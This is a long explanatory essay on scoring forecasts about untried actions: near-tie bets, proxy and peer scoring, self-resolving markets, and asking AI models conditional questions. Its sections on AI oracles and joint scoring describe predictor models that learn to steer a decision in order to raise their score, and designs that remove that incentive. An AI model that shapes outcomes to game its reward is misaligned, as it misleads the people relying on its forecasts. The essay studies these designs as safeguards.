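A government can pilot a policy in two districts, but it can't randomly decide whether a neighbor invades, a dam fails or another country signs a treaty, and no one can rerun a war that ended decades ago. The sponsor has to score forecasts about such conditions against whatever results are available. These may be outcomes observed when the condition occurs, outcomes of related events, or only other forecasters' answers. The less directly these results relate to what would happen under the condition, the less the scoring rewards forecasters for knowing it.

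### Bets that stand only after a near-tie

Dynomight describes an idea of Hanson's for elections, in which bets on whether a war will follow each candidate's victory would stand only if the vote was almost even. A candidate may win easily because a war was already looming, but the winner is close to random when a few hundred votes settle the result.

In the earlier 2016 election example, the forecasts of a North Korean attack were 33% under Clinton and 25% under Bush, although the choice of president did not affect the risk. Suppose bets stand only after near-ties, which each candidate is equally likely to win whether Kim Jong-un survives or falls. If near-ties are as common when Kim survives as when he falls, both forecasts are 29%, the causal probability. If they are twice as common when Kim survives, both forecasts rise to 36%. The sponsor still learns that the candidates are equally risky,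 but the 36% risk applies only to years with close elections.

Near-ties are also rare. If a near-tie has a 4% chance of happening, each candidate's bets stand only 2% of the time, so the sponsor has to make the stakes about 50 times larger to attract the same amount of research.

The method assumes that a close result has no effect of its own. In Dynomight's counterexample, candidate Y likes to undermine elections. If X wins narrowly, riots follow and foreign adversaries use the chaos to start wars. The market would then make X look more dangerous, even if X is safer after any clear result.

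### Adding causes to the condition

If a near-tie is unlikely, the sponsor can write the suspected common causes into the condition. To separate the effect of dismissing a chief executive from the effect of a recession, Dynomight describes four markets, covering dismissal and no dismissal, each with and without a recession. If dismissal raises the forecast both in a recession and outside one, the recession can't explain the increase.

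This works only if the sponsor includes everything that affects both the condition and the outcome, and nothing that the condition itself affects. The second requirement is easy to miss. Suppose the shares have a 40% chance of beating $100 if the company keeps its largest customer and a 10% chance if it doesn't, whoever is in charge. Dismissing the chief executive raises the chance of losing that customer from 20% to 60%, and so cuts the shares' chance of beating $100 from 34% to 22%. Markets that also condition on whether the customer stays won't show this 12-point drop, because their forecasts will be 40% if the customer stays and 10% if it leaves, with or without a dismissal.

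Dynomight advises against the method for these reasons, and because the answer depends on how the sponsor defines a recession. A simpler control is to have traders bet on the share price in two years, conditional on a dismissal within the next month. A fall in the price after that month can't have caused the dismissal. But a hidden motive, like the chair's suspected grudge in an earlier example, can still distort the forecasts.

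### Splitting a rare condition into steps

Suppose a ministry wants to know how likely fuel rationing would be if a hostile navy blockaded the country's main port. A blockade has a 1% chance of happening this year and would happen only after a border clash, which has a 10% chance. If the ministry waits for a clash before buying forecasts about the blockade, q, the probability of a blockade, will have risen from 1% to 10%. Research on the blockade scenario will then be worth ten times as much to a forecaster, but the ministry will get its answer late.

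If it needs the answer now, it can split the path from blockade to rationing into events that also happen for other reasons.

| Step | Chance | When anyone can check it |
|---|---|---|
| A blockade halves fuel imports | 80% | Only in a blockade |
| Halved imports bring reserves below 30 days | 60% | Also after strikes and storms |
| Reserves below 30 days lead to rationing | 50% | After any shortage |

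The product is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 24%. If imports halve for any reason in one year out of ten, bets on the second step settle ten times as often as direct bets on rationing in a blockade. The forecast for the first step is still as poorly rewarded as it was before the split.

Multiplying the steps assumes that each step is equally likely however the previous one came about, which may be wrong here. A government that expects a strike to end in a week may hold off rationing, but it would probably ration sooner in a blockade. If the last step has an 80% chance in a blockade instead of 50%, the answer rises from 24% to 38%. The product also leaves out other routes to rationing. If a blockade that leaves reserves above 30 days still has a 5% chance of causing rationing through panic buying, the original 24% becomes 27%.

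Forecasters must also estimate the probability of each step given the one before. If reserves fall below 30 days in 5% of all years and a forecaster uses that figure instead of the 60% conditional probability, the product drops to 2%.

Even small errors compound over a long chain. The next table assumes that forecasters are typically off by a factor of 1.2 on each step, for instance saying 60% when the true probability is 50%.

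| Steps | Error in the product if all errors point the same way | Typical error if they are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 3 | 1.7 times | 1.4 times |
| 6 | 3.0 times | 1.6 times |
| 10 | 6.2 times | 1.8 times |

If the ministry's forecasters overestimated all three steps by this much, the true chance of rationing is 14%, not 24%. Errors are often in the same direction, because the same people tend to estimate every step from the same history. Using different forecasters for different steps helps a little, but using only steps that somebody can check helps more.

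### Forecasting a piece of evidence instead

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* replaces the untested outcome with evidence that the sponsor will have whatever happens. In its main example, a company has developed two product lines and can launch only one. The manager has noisy, private evidence about them, and experts take turns forecasting what it shows. The manager then scores each forecast against that evidence, pays each expert for the improvement over the previous forecast, and launches the line that looks better. Because the payments don't depend on the launch, no expert gains by influencing the decision, and the manager never has to launch the line that looks worse to keep the experts honest.

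The ministry could similarly commission a war game of the blockade, seal the result, and ask forecasters whether the game ended in rationing.

The forecast then needs translating. Let a be the chance that the evidence points to an outcome if that outcome would really happen, and b the chance that it does so if the outcome would not. Someone who gives the outcome a probability of p should forecast

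f = b + (a − b)p,

and the sponsor can recover p as (f − b)/(a − b). In the paper's simulation, a is two-thirds and b is one-third. An expert who believes that success is 67% likely should therefore say there is a 56% chance that the evidence is favorable.

An error of size d in p becomes an error of (a − b)d in f. With the Brier score, this raises the expert's expected penalty by (a − b)²d², which is d²/9 here. In a called-off bet, the same error in p would raise it by q × d². Even evidence this weak therefore gives experts more reason to do research than a called-off bet does whenever q, the chance of the condition, is below 1/9, or about 11%.

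In the simulation, three learning algorithms forecast the evidence of a fourth, which then chose between two options. After about five million rounds, the fourth chose as well as an ideal reasoner who had seen all of their evidence. Nobody had tried the method on people when the paper appeared in 2023.

The simulated manager could learn from repeated launches how reliable the evidence was, but a ministry can't do that with a war that has never happened. A forecast of 56% implies a 67% chance of rationing if the war game is right two-thirds of the time, but a 78% chance if it is right 60% of the time. The method also assumes that the experts' evidence and the sponsor's are related only through the truth. If the forecasters and the designers of the war game all rely on the same inflated figure for fuel reserves, they will agree with each other and mislead the ministry. A forecaster who knows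 the designers' habits could also earn money without knowing anything about blockades.

The paper has two variants for a sponsor with no evidence of its own. In one, an advisor receives a share of the profit, and the other experts forecast the advisor's evidence. The profit depends on an outcome, so this variant doesn't work for a war that doesn't happen. In the other, the sponsor asks two experts to report their evidence and pays them for agreeing, with a penalty for agreement that would occur whatever evidence they had seen. The sponsor estimates that penalty from earlier, similar tasks. Both variants fail if the experts collude.

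Evidence of this kind may exist even for past events. Historians who disagree about what a general would have done with more troops could forecast whether the general's papers, due to open next year, contain a plan to attack. Scoring these forecasts would reward knowledge of the general's intentions, but not knowledge of how the attack would have gone.

### Predicting another forecaster

When no evidence will arrive to check forecasts against, the sponsor can score people against each other. In the original version, peer prediction, the sponsor pays each person according to how well their report predicts that of another person chosen at random. People who have studied the same question tend to have seen related evidence, so one person's findings help predict what another will report. According to *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), Miller and colleagues showed in 2005 that honesty is each person's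 best strategy under this scheme if everyone starts with the same beliefs and everyone else is honest. But other patterns of reporting are also stable, such as everyone giving the same answer regardless of what they have seen, and these can pay at least as well.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviewed more than 25 schemes of this type and found the evidence too sparse and weak to recommend using them yet. In an experiment by Gao and colleagues, online workers who repeatedly played a simple peer prediction game soon coordinated on false reports that paid more, while workers on a flat fee were more truthful. The game favored the flat fee because telling the truth took no effort. Baillon and colleagues tested effort directly by letting people do extra unpaid tasks to learn which of two boxes was the right one. People who bet on each other's answers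 did more of these tasks than people on a flat fee, but fewer than people who bet on the box itself.

Rewarding people simply for agreeing with each other also discourages them from using what only they know. Someone who recognizes an Iberian lynx in a photograph, but doubts that others will, does better to write just "lynx".

### Reciprocal scoring

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, try to reduce these problems by recruiting forecasters with strong records. They divide the forecasters into two teams that can't communicate, and pay each person more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls the truth a Schelling point here, an answer people choose because they expect others to choose it too.

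Because no bet has to settle, the sponsor can ask a causal question directly, such as how many people would die if a mask mandate began immediately and everything else stayed the same. Forecasters don't have to consider what sort of epidemic would lead a government to impose a mandate.

The sponsor can also pay forecasters immediately, which matters for catastrophes. Lehmann points out that someone whose fee depends on a firm surviving has a reason to report no risk of bankruptcy, because they would earn nothing for correctly predicting a collapse. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) focuses on reciprocal scoring partly because feedback on existential risks comes slowly.

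In their first study, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people ten questions that would resolve within a month, on subjects such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. The participants competed for $100 prizes under one of three rules. Each person's error score is relative to the first group's average, and lower scores are better.

| Who won the prizes | People | Median error score | Median time spent |
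|---|---|---|---|
| Winners drawn at random | 433 | −0.34 | 37 minutes |
| Those closest to the outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | 41 minutes |
| Those closest to a panel of top forecasters | 428 | −0.52 | 44 minutes |

Predicting the panel worked about as well as predicting the outcomes. On a second measure, which covered each person's whole range of estimates, it did slightly worse (−0.51 against −0.61). Lehmann notes, however, that the participants were predicting experts they had reason to think were more accurate than themselves. The proposed method has two teams of equals predict each other, and they might behave differently.

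Private information is still a difficulty. Karger and colleagues calculate that if each of 50 opponents has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. But one reader hardly changes the other team's median forecast without persuading teammates, so team members have to share what they learn.

### A market that settles on its own last price

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, replace the other team with whoever happens to trade last.

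1. Traders arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts and may replace the current one once.
2. After each forecast, the market ends with probability α (alpha).
3. The last k traders receive a flat fee.
4. Everyone else receives a payment that depends on the final forecast.

If a trader moves the forecast from g to f and the final forecast is r, the payment on a $100 scale is

100 × [r ln(f/g) + (1 − r) ln((1 − f)/(1 − g))].

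This is the logarithmic market scoring rule with the final forecast in place of the outcome. A trader who moves the forecast from 50% to 70% earns $16.70 if the market ends at 80%, earns $8.23 if it ends at 70%, and loses $8.72 if it ends at 50%. To have about T traders scored this way, the sponsor sets α to 1/(T + k).

The flat fee is there because a trader close to the end could profit by misleading the last trader. An earlier trader has less influence, since the last trader will have seen many clues that the earlier one hasn't. The number of later traders needed depends on how accurate the clues are. If each trader's clue is right 90% of the time, 11 later traders are enough to guarantee that an honest trader's belief is within one percentage point of the final forecast they expect. The number rises to 62 under the same formula if each clue is right two-thirds of the time.

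Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is a stable strategy, and that if everyone repeats one forecast, the scored traders after the first earn nothing. The proof assumes that traders start from the same beliefs and that their clues are independent given the truth. The same assumptions make honesty stable in ordinary prediction markets, but they matter more here because no outcome will ever correct the price.

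They call for experiments on their design. Two earlier experiments, both covered in Lehmann's review, tested simpler self-resolving markets, which paid out at a closing or average price. In one, these markets estimated the share of black balls in an urn as accurately as ordinary markets did, but so many participants failed the comprehension check that they may not have understood how the two kinds of market differed. In the other, which had only 78 participants, the self-resolving markets did slightly worse than the ordinary one, and no better than chance on yes-or-no questions.

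### When everyone makes the same mistake

Suppose a standard model puts the chance of rationing at 10%, but one forecaster knows it is 30%. If the other team follows the model, reporting 30% costs this forecaster 0.20², or 4 cents on a one-dollar prize, while reporting 10% costs nothing. Scoring people against each other therefore penalizes the person the sponsor most needs to hear from. A called-off bet would reward that person for dissenting, but if the condition has only a 1% chance of occurring, the expected reward is just 0.04 cents.

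The second study by Karger and colleagues suggests that forecasters can agree closely without being accurate. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated US deaths from COVID-19 that year, first as things stood (the baseline) and then under each of 13 policies. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Their pooled baseline forecast was 280,000 deaths, but the actual figure was just under 379,000, close to their 75th percentile. They also forecast about 110,000 deaths for 2021, but almost 317,000 people had died that year by late September. These errors don't prove that the policy estimates were wrong, but only the baseline forecasts could be checked directly. The forecasters also rated a strict three-week stay-at-home order as the best single policy, while several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Karger and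 colleagues suggest that the order in their question was stricter than most that were issued.

Tests on questions that do resolve are more encouraging. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) scored forecasters against a stand-in for the outcome. This was competitive with ordinary scoring in a geopolitical tournament when there were few questions. *Proxy Scoring Enables Benchmarking LLM Forecasters Without Waiting for Outcomes* (Hege and Kutyniok, 2026) scored AI models against the pooled forecasts of other models. The results correlated strongly with eventual accuracy, but only if the pooling method pushed the combined forecast away from 50%. Simple averages and medians could do poorly. On all these questions, though, the forecasters could draw on a long record of similar events, and they are more likely to share an error about something nobody has tried.

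A sponsor can test for this before relying on the method. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which applies peer prediction to language models, recommends validating the method on a small set of tasks with known answers. For the blockade, the tasks could be past port closures that the forecasters haven't studied. The sponsor can also set up teams that use different models and histories, and pay a separate prize for the best argument that both medians are wrong.

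### Choosing a method, or giving no number

| Kind of condition | Method to try first | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Another party's decision by a vote that could be close | Bets that stand only after a near-tie | A close result has no effect of its own |
| Another party's decision with known, measurable causes | Adding those causes to the condition | The list is complete and includes no effects of the decision |
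| A war or disaster that develops in familiar stages | A chain of steps | Each step works the same way in the branch as elsewhere |
| Any condition on which the sponsor will soon have fresh evidence | Proxy forecasting | The evidence is independent and of known reliability |
| A catastrophe, or an outcome decades away | Reciprocal scoring | The teams work hard and don't share an error |
| A past event that went otherwise | Proxy forecasting if archives are due to open, otherwise reciprocal scoring | As above, and the answer may still be only a range |

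A range is the honest answer when the result depends on something that nobody can check. In the example of the 1,000 firms, the share of unsuccessful firms that would have beaten $100 under a new chief executive was 13% or 38%, depending on an assumption that no experiment can test. Without such an assumption, the figures are consistent with any share from 13% to 54%. Adding forecasters wouldn't narrow this range. For the blockade, the ministry could report 24% to 38% and say that the answer depends on how soon the government would start rationing.

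Ordinary scoring rules don't reward people for honestly giving a range. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh et al., 2025) shows that a sponsor can fix this by randomly choosing how to turn the range into a single forecast before scoring it. The score still needs an outcome, so the method doesn't help with questions about what would have happened in the past. For those, the sponsor has to ask for the range directly and check the reasons given for each end.

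A range is enough if every value in it leads to the same decision. If the ministry would build more fuel storage at any risk above 20%, it doesn't need to choose between 24% and 38%.

The sponsor should publish no number if nobody can say which version of the condition the forecasters had in mind, if the forecasters do no better than chance on the most similar questions that have answers, or if their only evidence about what would happen under the condition is one another's opinions. A reader could not distinguish such a group's median of 30% from the same median given by people who knew something.

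## Asking an AI system about actions it does not expect to be taken

A board can ask an AI system what would happen to the company's shares if it dismissed the chief executive, and get an answer in seconds without traders, deposits or insurers. Developers shape the system's answers with a training signal instead of payments. This signal is a score that determines how they adjust the system after each example. When they train it on real outcomes, the signal, like a payment, is weaker on average when the condition is unlikely.

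With the Brier score, let r be the model's forecast of Y under action A, p the true chance, and q the share of training examples in which A happens. The average correction to r is proportional to

q(r − p),

which is zero for an action that never appears. If all 10,000 patients in a clinic's records received the standard treatment, a model that gives the new treatment a 1% chance of working gets the same training score as a model that gives it 99%. The answer then depends on how the model generalizes from everything else in its training. It may still be a good answer, for instance if the model has learned from trials of similar drugs, but nothing in the clinic's records has tested it.

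Training on old records at least does not reward a model for steering a decision, because the outcomes are already fixed. *Joint Scoring Rules* lists ways the reward could return. Developers might keep whichever version of a model scores best in live use, or a model might compare possible answers by the score each would lead to. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose fitting the model to a fixed body of data and keeping the effects of its released answers out of training. Their safety argument does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data, which are the usual problem with an action nobody has tried.

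### Forecasts that change what they predict

A performative forecast influences the outcome it predicts. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, a large COVID-19 outbreak is certain unless officials order social distancing, which always prevents it. They give the order if the forecast chance of an outbreak is above 50%. Any forecast above 50% is therefore wrong because no outbreak follows, and any forecast of 50% or less is wrong because one does. But the conditional forecast (100% without the order, 0% with it) is correct whatever the officials do.

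Even when an unconditional forecast has a correct value, the scoring rule may not reward it. Suppose the chance of a run on a bank is 20% plus six-tenths of whatever chance a trusted forecaster publishes. The only accurate forecast is 50%, since 20% + 0.6 × 50% = 50%, and its expected Brier penalty is 0.25. Publishing 0% or 100% lowers the penalty to 0.20, and no forecast has a worse expected score than the accurate one. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that the best-scoring report generally differs from what the forecaster believes. For yes-or-no questions on which the forecast has limited influence, they can design scores that bring the best-scoring report as close to the forecaster's belief as they like. They also prove that this is impossible with three or more outcomes.

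Conditioning works when the forecast affects the outcome Y only through A, and nothing else affects both A and Y. The chance of Y given A is then the same whatever the forecaster reports, which Boeken and colleagues call forecast-invariance. They prove that if we know only which variables influence which, this is the only case where a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist.

The condition can easily fail. If the 100% forecast frightens people into staying at home without an order, it has affected the outbreak by another route. The condition also fails when there is hidden information. In the example of the 1,000 firms, 12% of the firms that dismissed their chief executive beat $100. If publishing that figure persuaded the 40 sound firms in that group to keep their chief executives, only troubled firms would still dismiss theirs, and the correct figure would fall to 5%.

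Forecast-invariance also guarantees only that a right answer exists. The impossibility theorem covered earlier shows that an ordinary score can still reward a wrong one.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes the counterfactual oracle as a way to remove the reward for influencing events. An oracle here is an AI system that only answers questions.

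1. A user asks about something that an automatic system can measure later, such as a company's profit.
2. The oracle produces an answer, which nobody has seen yet.
3. With a small probability, a random draw erases the answer. Nobody ever reads it, and the automatic system waits for the outcome and applies a proper scoring rule.
4. Otherwise, the oracle's episode ends with a reward of zero, and only then does the user read the answer.

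This method applies randomized resolution to whether the answer is read, rather than to which option is chosen. Any answer that someone reads scores zero, so the system can't raise its score by influencing readers. The best-scoring answer is the expected outcome if nobody reads it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When somebody read the forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. For unread forecasts the network's error fell to zero, but for the others it did not. A company that would have earned 6 got a forecast of 6 and then earned 7.8. (A forecast of 10.5 would have made itself true.)

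This kind of error is welcome in a warning. In the outbreak example, the oracle answers 100% if officials would do nothing without a forecast. The officials then read the forecast, order distancing and prevent the outbreak. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that will prove false because somebody acted on them.

The design doesn't by itself produce good answers about untried actions. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment whenever the answer is erased. A clinic could choose the treatment at random in those cases, but it would need many patients. If it erases 1% of answers and has two treatments, each treatment produces a scored result for one patient in 200. Getting 1,000 results for each would take 200,000 patients, and the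 clinic would have to treat 2,000 of them without the model's advice. Training on a question about share prices in two years would also mean waiting two years for the result.

They suggest a cheaper comparison for a funder choosing among research projects, using an oracle that can only pick from a list. The funder pays for the recommended project and one drawn at random, then rewards the oracle according to how much better its recommendation did. The random draw yields results for some projects that the oracle rated poorly, although in this design the funder does read the oracle's answer.

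The unread episodes may also be unusual. If a city has relied on a traffic forecast every morning for years, a morning without one will be abnormal, and the rarer the erasures, the more abnormal it will be. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes expect users who don't get an answer to rephrase the question and ask again. The answer they then get will influence the outcome used to score the erased forecast. Similarly, if two companies each have a counterfactual oracle, each oracle predicts a world in which people read the other's forecast, so predictions can again become self-fulfilling.

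Rubi and Johannes consider having the oracle predict a world where no oracle can exist, but they don't know how to train for that, and such a world might be too different from ours to be informative. They also suggest predicting what would happen if users received a fixed forecast from some simpler system, which would keep the imagined world closer to the real one. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* has the erasures happen only inside the model the system uses for planning, so users never lose an answer. However, there are then no real unread episodes to check the imagined ones against.

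### Making forecasters compete

*Joint Scoring Rules*, by Rubi Hudson, uses two or more forecasters without hiding any information. Each forecaster receives its own score minus the average score of the others, so the final scores always sum to zero. The sponsor takes the option that received the single most favorable forecast.

In the earlier clinic example, a single expert gained about 6 cents by reporting 20% for the standard treatment (truly 50%), which led the clinic to use the new one (truly 25%). If a rival honestly reports 50%, the clinic uses the standard treatment anyway, and the expert who lied loses 0.30², or 9 cents. If both report 20%, the clinic uses the new treatment, but neither gains anything because their scores cancel. Either could then earn 9 cents by switching to the truth.

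Hudson proves that if all the forecasters know the true probabilities, then in every equilibrium the sponsor takes the best option and all the forecasters report honestly about it (Theorem 2). An equilibrium is a set of reports in which no forecaster could gain by changing only its own. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this result (Theorem 6), so developers are unlikely to create the incentive by accident.

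The guarantee is much weaker for the options not taken, because forecasters gain nothing by either lying or telling the truth about them. The only check is that a forecaster can overpraise an option to get it chosen and profit from a rival's bigger error. In the clinic, this means reporting just over 50% for the new treatment, which loses the forecaster at least 0.25², or 0.0625. A rival who reported 1% would lose only 0.24², or 0.0576, so the forecaster would not profit. Under the Brier score, any forecast for the new treatment between 0% and 50% can therefore go uncorrected. The logarithmic score would rule out forecasts below about 8%, but that still leaves a wide range around the true 25%.

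Hudson suggests two ways to do better. The first is for the sponsor to take an option that the forecasters disagree about whenever one exists. This makes honesty strictly best for every option, but the slightest noise in the forecasts leaves the sponsor choosing more or less at random. The second, more practical way is to randomize among the options the sponsor would be willing to try. Honesty is then strictly best for all of those, and the sponsor never has to risk a catastrophic option. The incentive is still small for an option with a small chance of being chosen, unless the sponsor also weights the scores.

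Hudson tested the zero-sum score in a toy world with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately let models improve their scores by influencing the choice. Under an ordinary score, models became the most accurate about whichever action was chosen, but their average accuracy across all actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. Under the zero-sum score, both kinds of accuracy and the decision maker's results kept improving. Hudson also took models that had already learned to steer the choice and trained them to compete against slightly different versions of themselves. This undid the steering faster and more fully than removing the reward for it.

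In the main experiments, every action had some chance of being chosen, so the results provide little evidence about actions that are never chosen. Competition also can't expose an error that both models share. If two copies of one model both give the new treatment a 5% chance, both score zero, and neither has an incentive to revise its forecast.

### How well current models answer conditional questions

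Language models are now close to the best human forecasters on ordinary forecasting questions. Conditional questions are harder to grade, because we can observe only one course of events in the real world. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *ForecastBench-Sim* by asking 24 models about simulated worlds. They paused each simulation, gave the models a written report of its state, and restarted it 1,000 times to measure how often each event followed.

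The test of ordinary conditionals used a strategy game in which five computer-controlled civilizations compete. A model first forecast an event, then learned one true fact about the game's future and forecast the event again. When the fact should have moved the forecast by more than 5 percentage points, models moved it in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they misjudged the size of the change so badly that, on average, the new forecasts were no better than the old ones.

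| Forecast after learning the fact | Average squared error | Equivalent typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 24 models | 0.119 | 34 points |
| Event's base rate in other games, ignoring the fact | 0.064 | 25 points |
| Event's true overall probability, ignoring the fact | 0.015 | 12 points |

No model beat the base rate. These figures probably understate what the best systems can do, because Lee and colleagues ran the models at their lowest reasoning settings where they could and showed them only a summary of each game. However, the models could have matched the base rate without more reasoning or more information about each game.

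The models predicted an intervention's effects better when they knew how it worked. In simulated epidemics, the prompt stated that 25%, 50% or 90% of people would receive a vaccine that cut the chance of infection per exposure by 95%. All 23 models that answered every question beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine. Their average error was about 0.7, compared with 2.86 for that forecast, and more capable models tended to do better. This test had only 24 questions. Without a vaccine, only 7 of the 24 models beat a textbook set of epidemic equations that used just the information in the report.

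Models also overestimate the chances of rare events. In a city simulator, Lee and colleagues asked models about 940 events with true chances of 5% or less, averaging 1.5%. The models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%, with more capable models generally closer to the truth. A sponsor who asks a model for q, the chance that a rare condition occurs, should therefore expect the answer to be too high.

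### Whether the answers fit together

Three of a model's answers must satisfy

P(A) × P(Y|A) = P(A and Y).

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested this and nine similar rules on models of that time, such as GPT-4o. Forecasters that came closer to obeying the conditional rules were also more accurate, with correlations above 0.9, so inconsistency is a useful sign of error. However, adjusting a model's forecasts to obey some of the rules made them neither more accurate nor more consistent with the other rules.

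A study of current models supports treating inconsistency between a model's answers as a symptom of error. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven models short sets of records and asked, in separate conversations, for the chance of an event, the chance of each possible hidden explanation, and the chance of the event under each explanation. Combining the last two answers should reproduce the first. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct and combined answers differed by less than 2 percentage points on average. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the gap was equivalent to about 9 points for probabilities near 50%. In every model, larger gaps went with larger errors. Longer reasoning on the same question didn't narrow the gaps. When the two answers were far apart, the combined answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini 3.8 Flash but only 28% of the time for Haiku.

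Consistency checks are a weak test when the action is unlikely. If q is 2%, changing P(Y|A) from 12% to 60% changes the overall chance of Y by about one percentage point, which is easy to miss. Checking the multiplication rule is more sensitive, but P(A and Y) would be 0.24% in one case and 1.2% in the other, and models are unreliable with numbers that small.

### Confusing "given" with "because of"

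Potash also tested whether models distinguish P(Y|A) from P(Y|do A). The test used records of how many batteries kept their capacity after slow or fast charging. Technicians had chosen the charging method, and according to the prompt, only the battery's production line affected both the choice and the result. In 68 of 70 cases, the model's answer about imposing a method matched the result of correctly adjusting its own figures for production line. In the other two, the model gave the unadjusted success rate among batteries that technicians had charged that way. DeepSeek V4-Pro answered 67% when the correct figure was 60.5%, and GLM 5.3 answered 37.5% when it was 27.5%. When asked, both models correctly gave every number needed for the right answer.

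This mistake is rare when the prompt names the common cause and supplies the counts, but boards and ministries can seldom write such a prompt. *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) studied small, specially trained models on data with a hidden common cause, where the correlation had the opposite sign from the true effect. When the models had both ordinary records and experimental results, their answers about interventions tended to follow the misleading records. Doubling the number of experimental results didn't fix this, but deleting the ordinary records did. Much larger models may not behave the same way, but a sponsor who has both kinds of evidence can easily ask the question with and without the ordinary records.

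### A procedure for asking

1. Describe the action fully, including who takes it, when, and what happens next. Say whether anyone affected will see the forecast. If publication could change the outcome by itself, keep the answer private or make publication part of the condition.

2. Ask both versions of the question in separate conversations. For the "given" version, the prompt can state that the board has dismissed the chief executive for unknown reasons. For the "because of" version, it can state that a lottery picked this company and the board dismissed the chief executive for that reason alone. In the example of the 1,000 firms, the right answers are 12% and 33%. If the model gives the same number for both, ask why boards usually take this action and what else those reasons would affect.

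3. Ask separately for P(A), P(Y), P(A and Y), and the chance of Y with and without A. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) distinguishes asking in separate chats from asking in a single one, which is an easier test because the model can make later answers fit earlier ones. Put each question in three wordings and average the answers, since some of the inconsistency is only sensitivity to wording. Treat a remaining gap of more than about 12 points near 50% as a warning. In Potash's study, gaps that large went with errors two to five times the usual size.

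4. Replace the action with something irrelevant, such as a new company letterhead. The forecast should hardly move. An earlier *ForecastBench-Sim* paper (June 2026) ran a control like this on Claude Opus 4.5. An empty condition left its accuracy about the same, while a real intervention made it much worse, so the trouble lay in predicting the intervention's effect and not in the conditional wording.

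5. Repeat the earlier check with last quarter's unpublished sales. In the "because of" version, the answer should be the same with and without the action. If it isn't, the model is treating the action as a clue.

6. Check the size of the effect separately from its direction. Vary the strength of the action, as Lee and colleagues did with vaccine coverage, and compare the answers with a base rate or a simple calculation. If the model can't beat the simple method on similar questions with known answers, use the model to suggest which way the outcome will move and the simple method to estimate how far.

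7. For a choice that comes up often, take some options by lot and score the model on the results, with the weights described earlier. For a single choice, ask a model from a different developer as well. If the two disagree, have each one name a fact that would change its forecast, and look that fact up before deciding.

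## Auditing conditional forecasts once results come in

A sponsor who collects conditional forecasts from experts, traders or AI models can check only those whose conditions occur. If there are 200 forecasts, each about a different condition with a 2% chance of occurring, the sponsor will be able to check four on average. With 100 such forecasts, there is a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) that the sponsor can't check any, assuming the conditions are independent. If all 200 forecasts instead depend on the same candidate winning an election, and that candidate has a 2% chance, the sponsor has a 2% chance of being able to check all of them and a 98% chance of being able to check none.

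Four results are weak evidence of forecasters' accuracy. If each forecast gave Y a 12% chance and Y never happened, the forecasters would seem to have done well. But that outcome has a 24% chance even if the true chance of Y was 30%, compared with 60% if 12% was right. To measure how often Y follows forecasts of about 30%, with a standard error of 5 points, a sponsor needs about 84 results. If each condition has a 2% chance of being met, that takes about 4,200 forecasts.

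### Why the results are not a fair sample

Most of the results come from forecasts about the more likely conditions. If 100 forecasts concern conditions with a 20% chance and another 100 concern conditions with a 2% chance, the sponsor can expect 20 results from the first group and two from the second. A good overall score would then be almost no evidence that the forecasts about the unlikely conditions are accurate.

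The sponsor's choices also distort the record. Suppose two options each have a 50% chance of success, and each forecast is independently equally likely to be 10 points too high or 10 points too low. If the sponsor takes the option with the higher forecast, that forecast will be 60% three times out of four and 40% otherwise, for an average of 55%. The forecasters are right on average, but they will look 5 points too optimistic on the chosen options. Forecasts that are too low tend to escape notice because the sponsor passes over those options.

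Hidden information can also make a well-calibrated forecast unsafe to act on. Forecasts are calibrated if events given a 12% chance happen 12% of the time. In the example of the 1,000 firms, 12% of those that dismissed their chief executive beat $100, so traders who said 12% will look perfectly calibrated. But if a lottery had decided which firms dismissed their chief executive, 33% of those firms would have beaten $100. To show that a board can safely act on a forecast, the sponsor therefore needs results from options chosen at random, as well as good calibration.

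### Weighting the results

A sponsor who chose partly by lot can correct the record with the same weights that corrected the payments. Let s be the penalty on a forecast that got a result, and let w be one over the probability with which the sponsor took that option. The weighted average penalty is

Σ ws / Σ w,

and the effective sample size is

(Σ w)² / Σ w².

The second formula gives the number of equally weighted results that would be about as informative.

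Suppose a company makes 100 decisions, each between two options, and has forecasts for both options each time. It picks its favorite with 95% probability and the other with 5%.

| | Favorites | Other options |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts made | 100 | 100 |
| Results | 95 | 5 |
| Weight of each result | 1.05 | 20 |
| Average Brier penalty | 0.15 | 0.35 |

The weighted average of the 100 penalties is 0.25, which is also the penalty for answering 50% to every question. So over the whole set, the forecasters seem to have done no better than if they had answered 50% every time, even though the plain average of their penalties is only 0.16.

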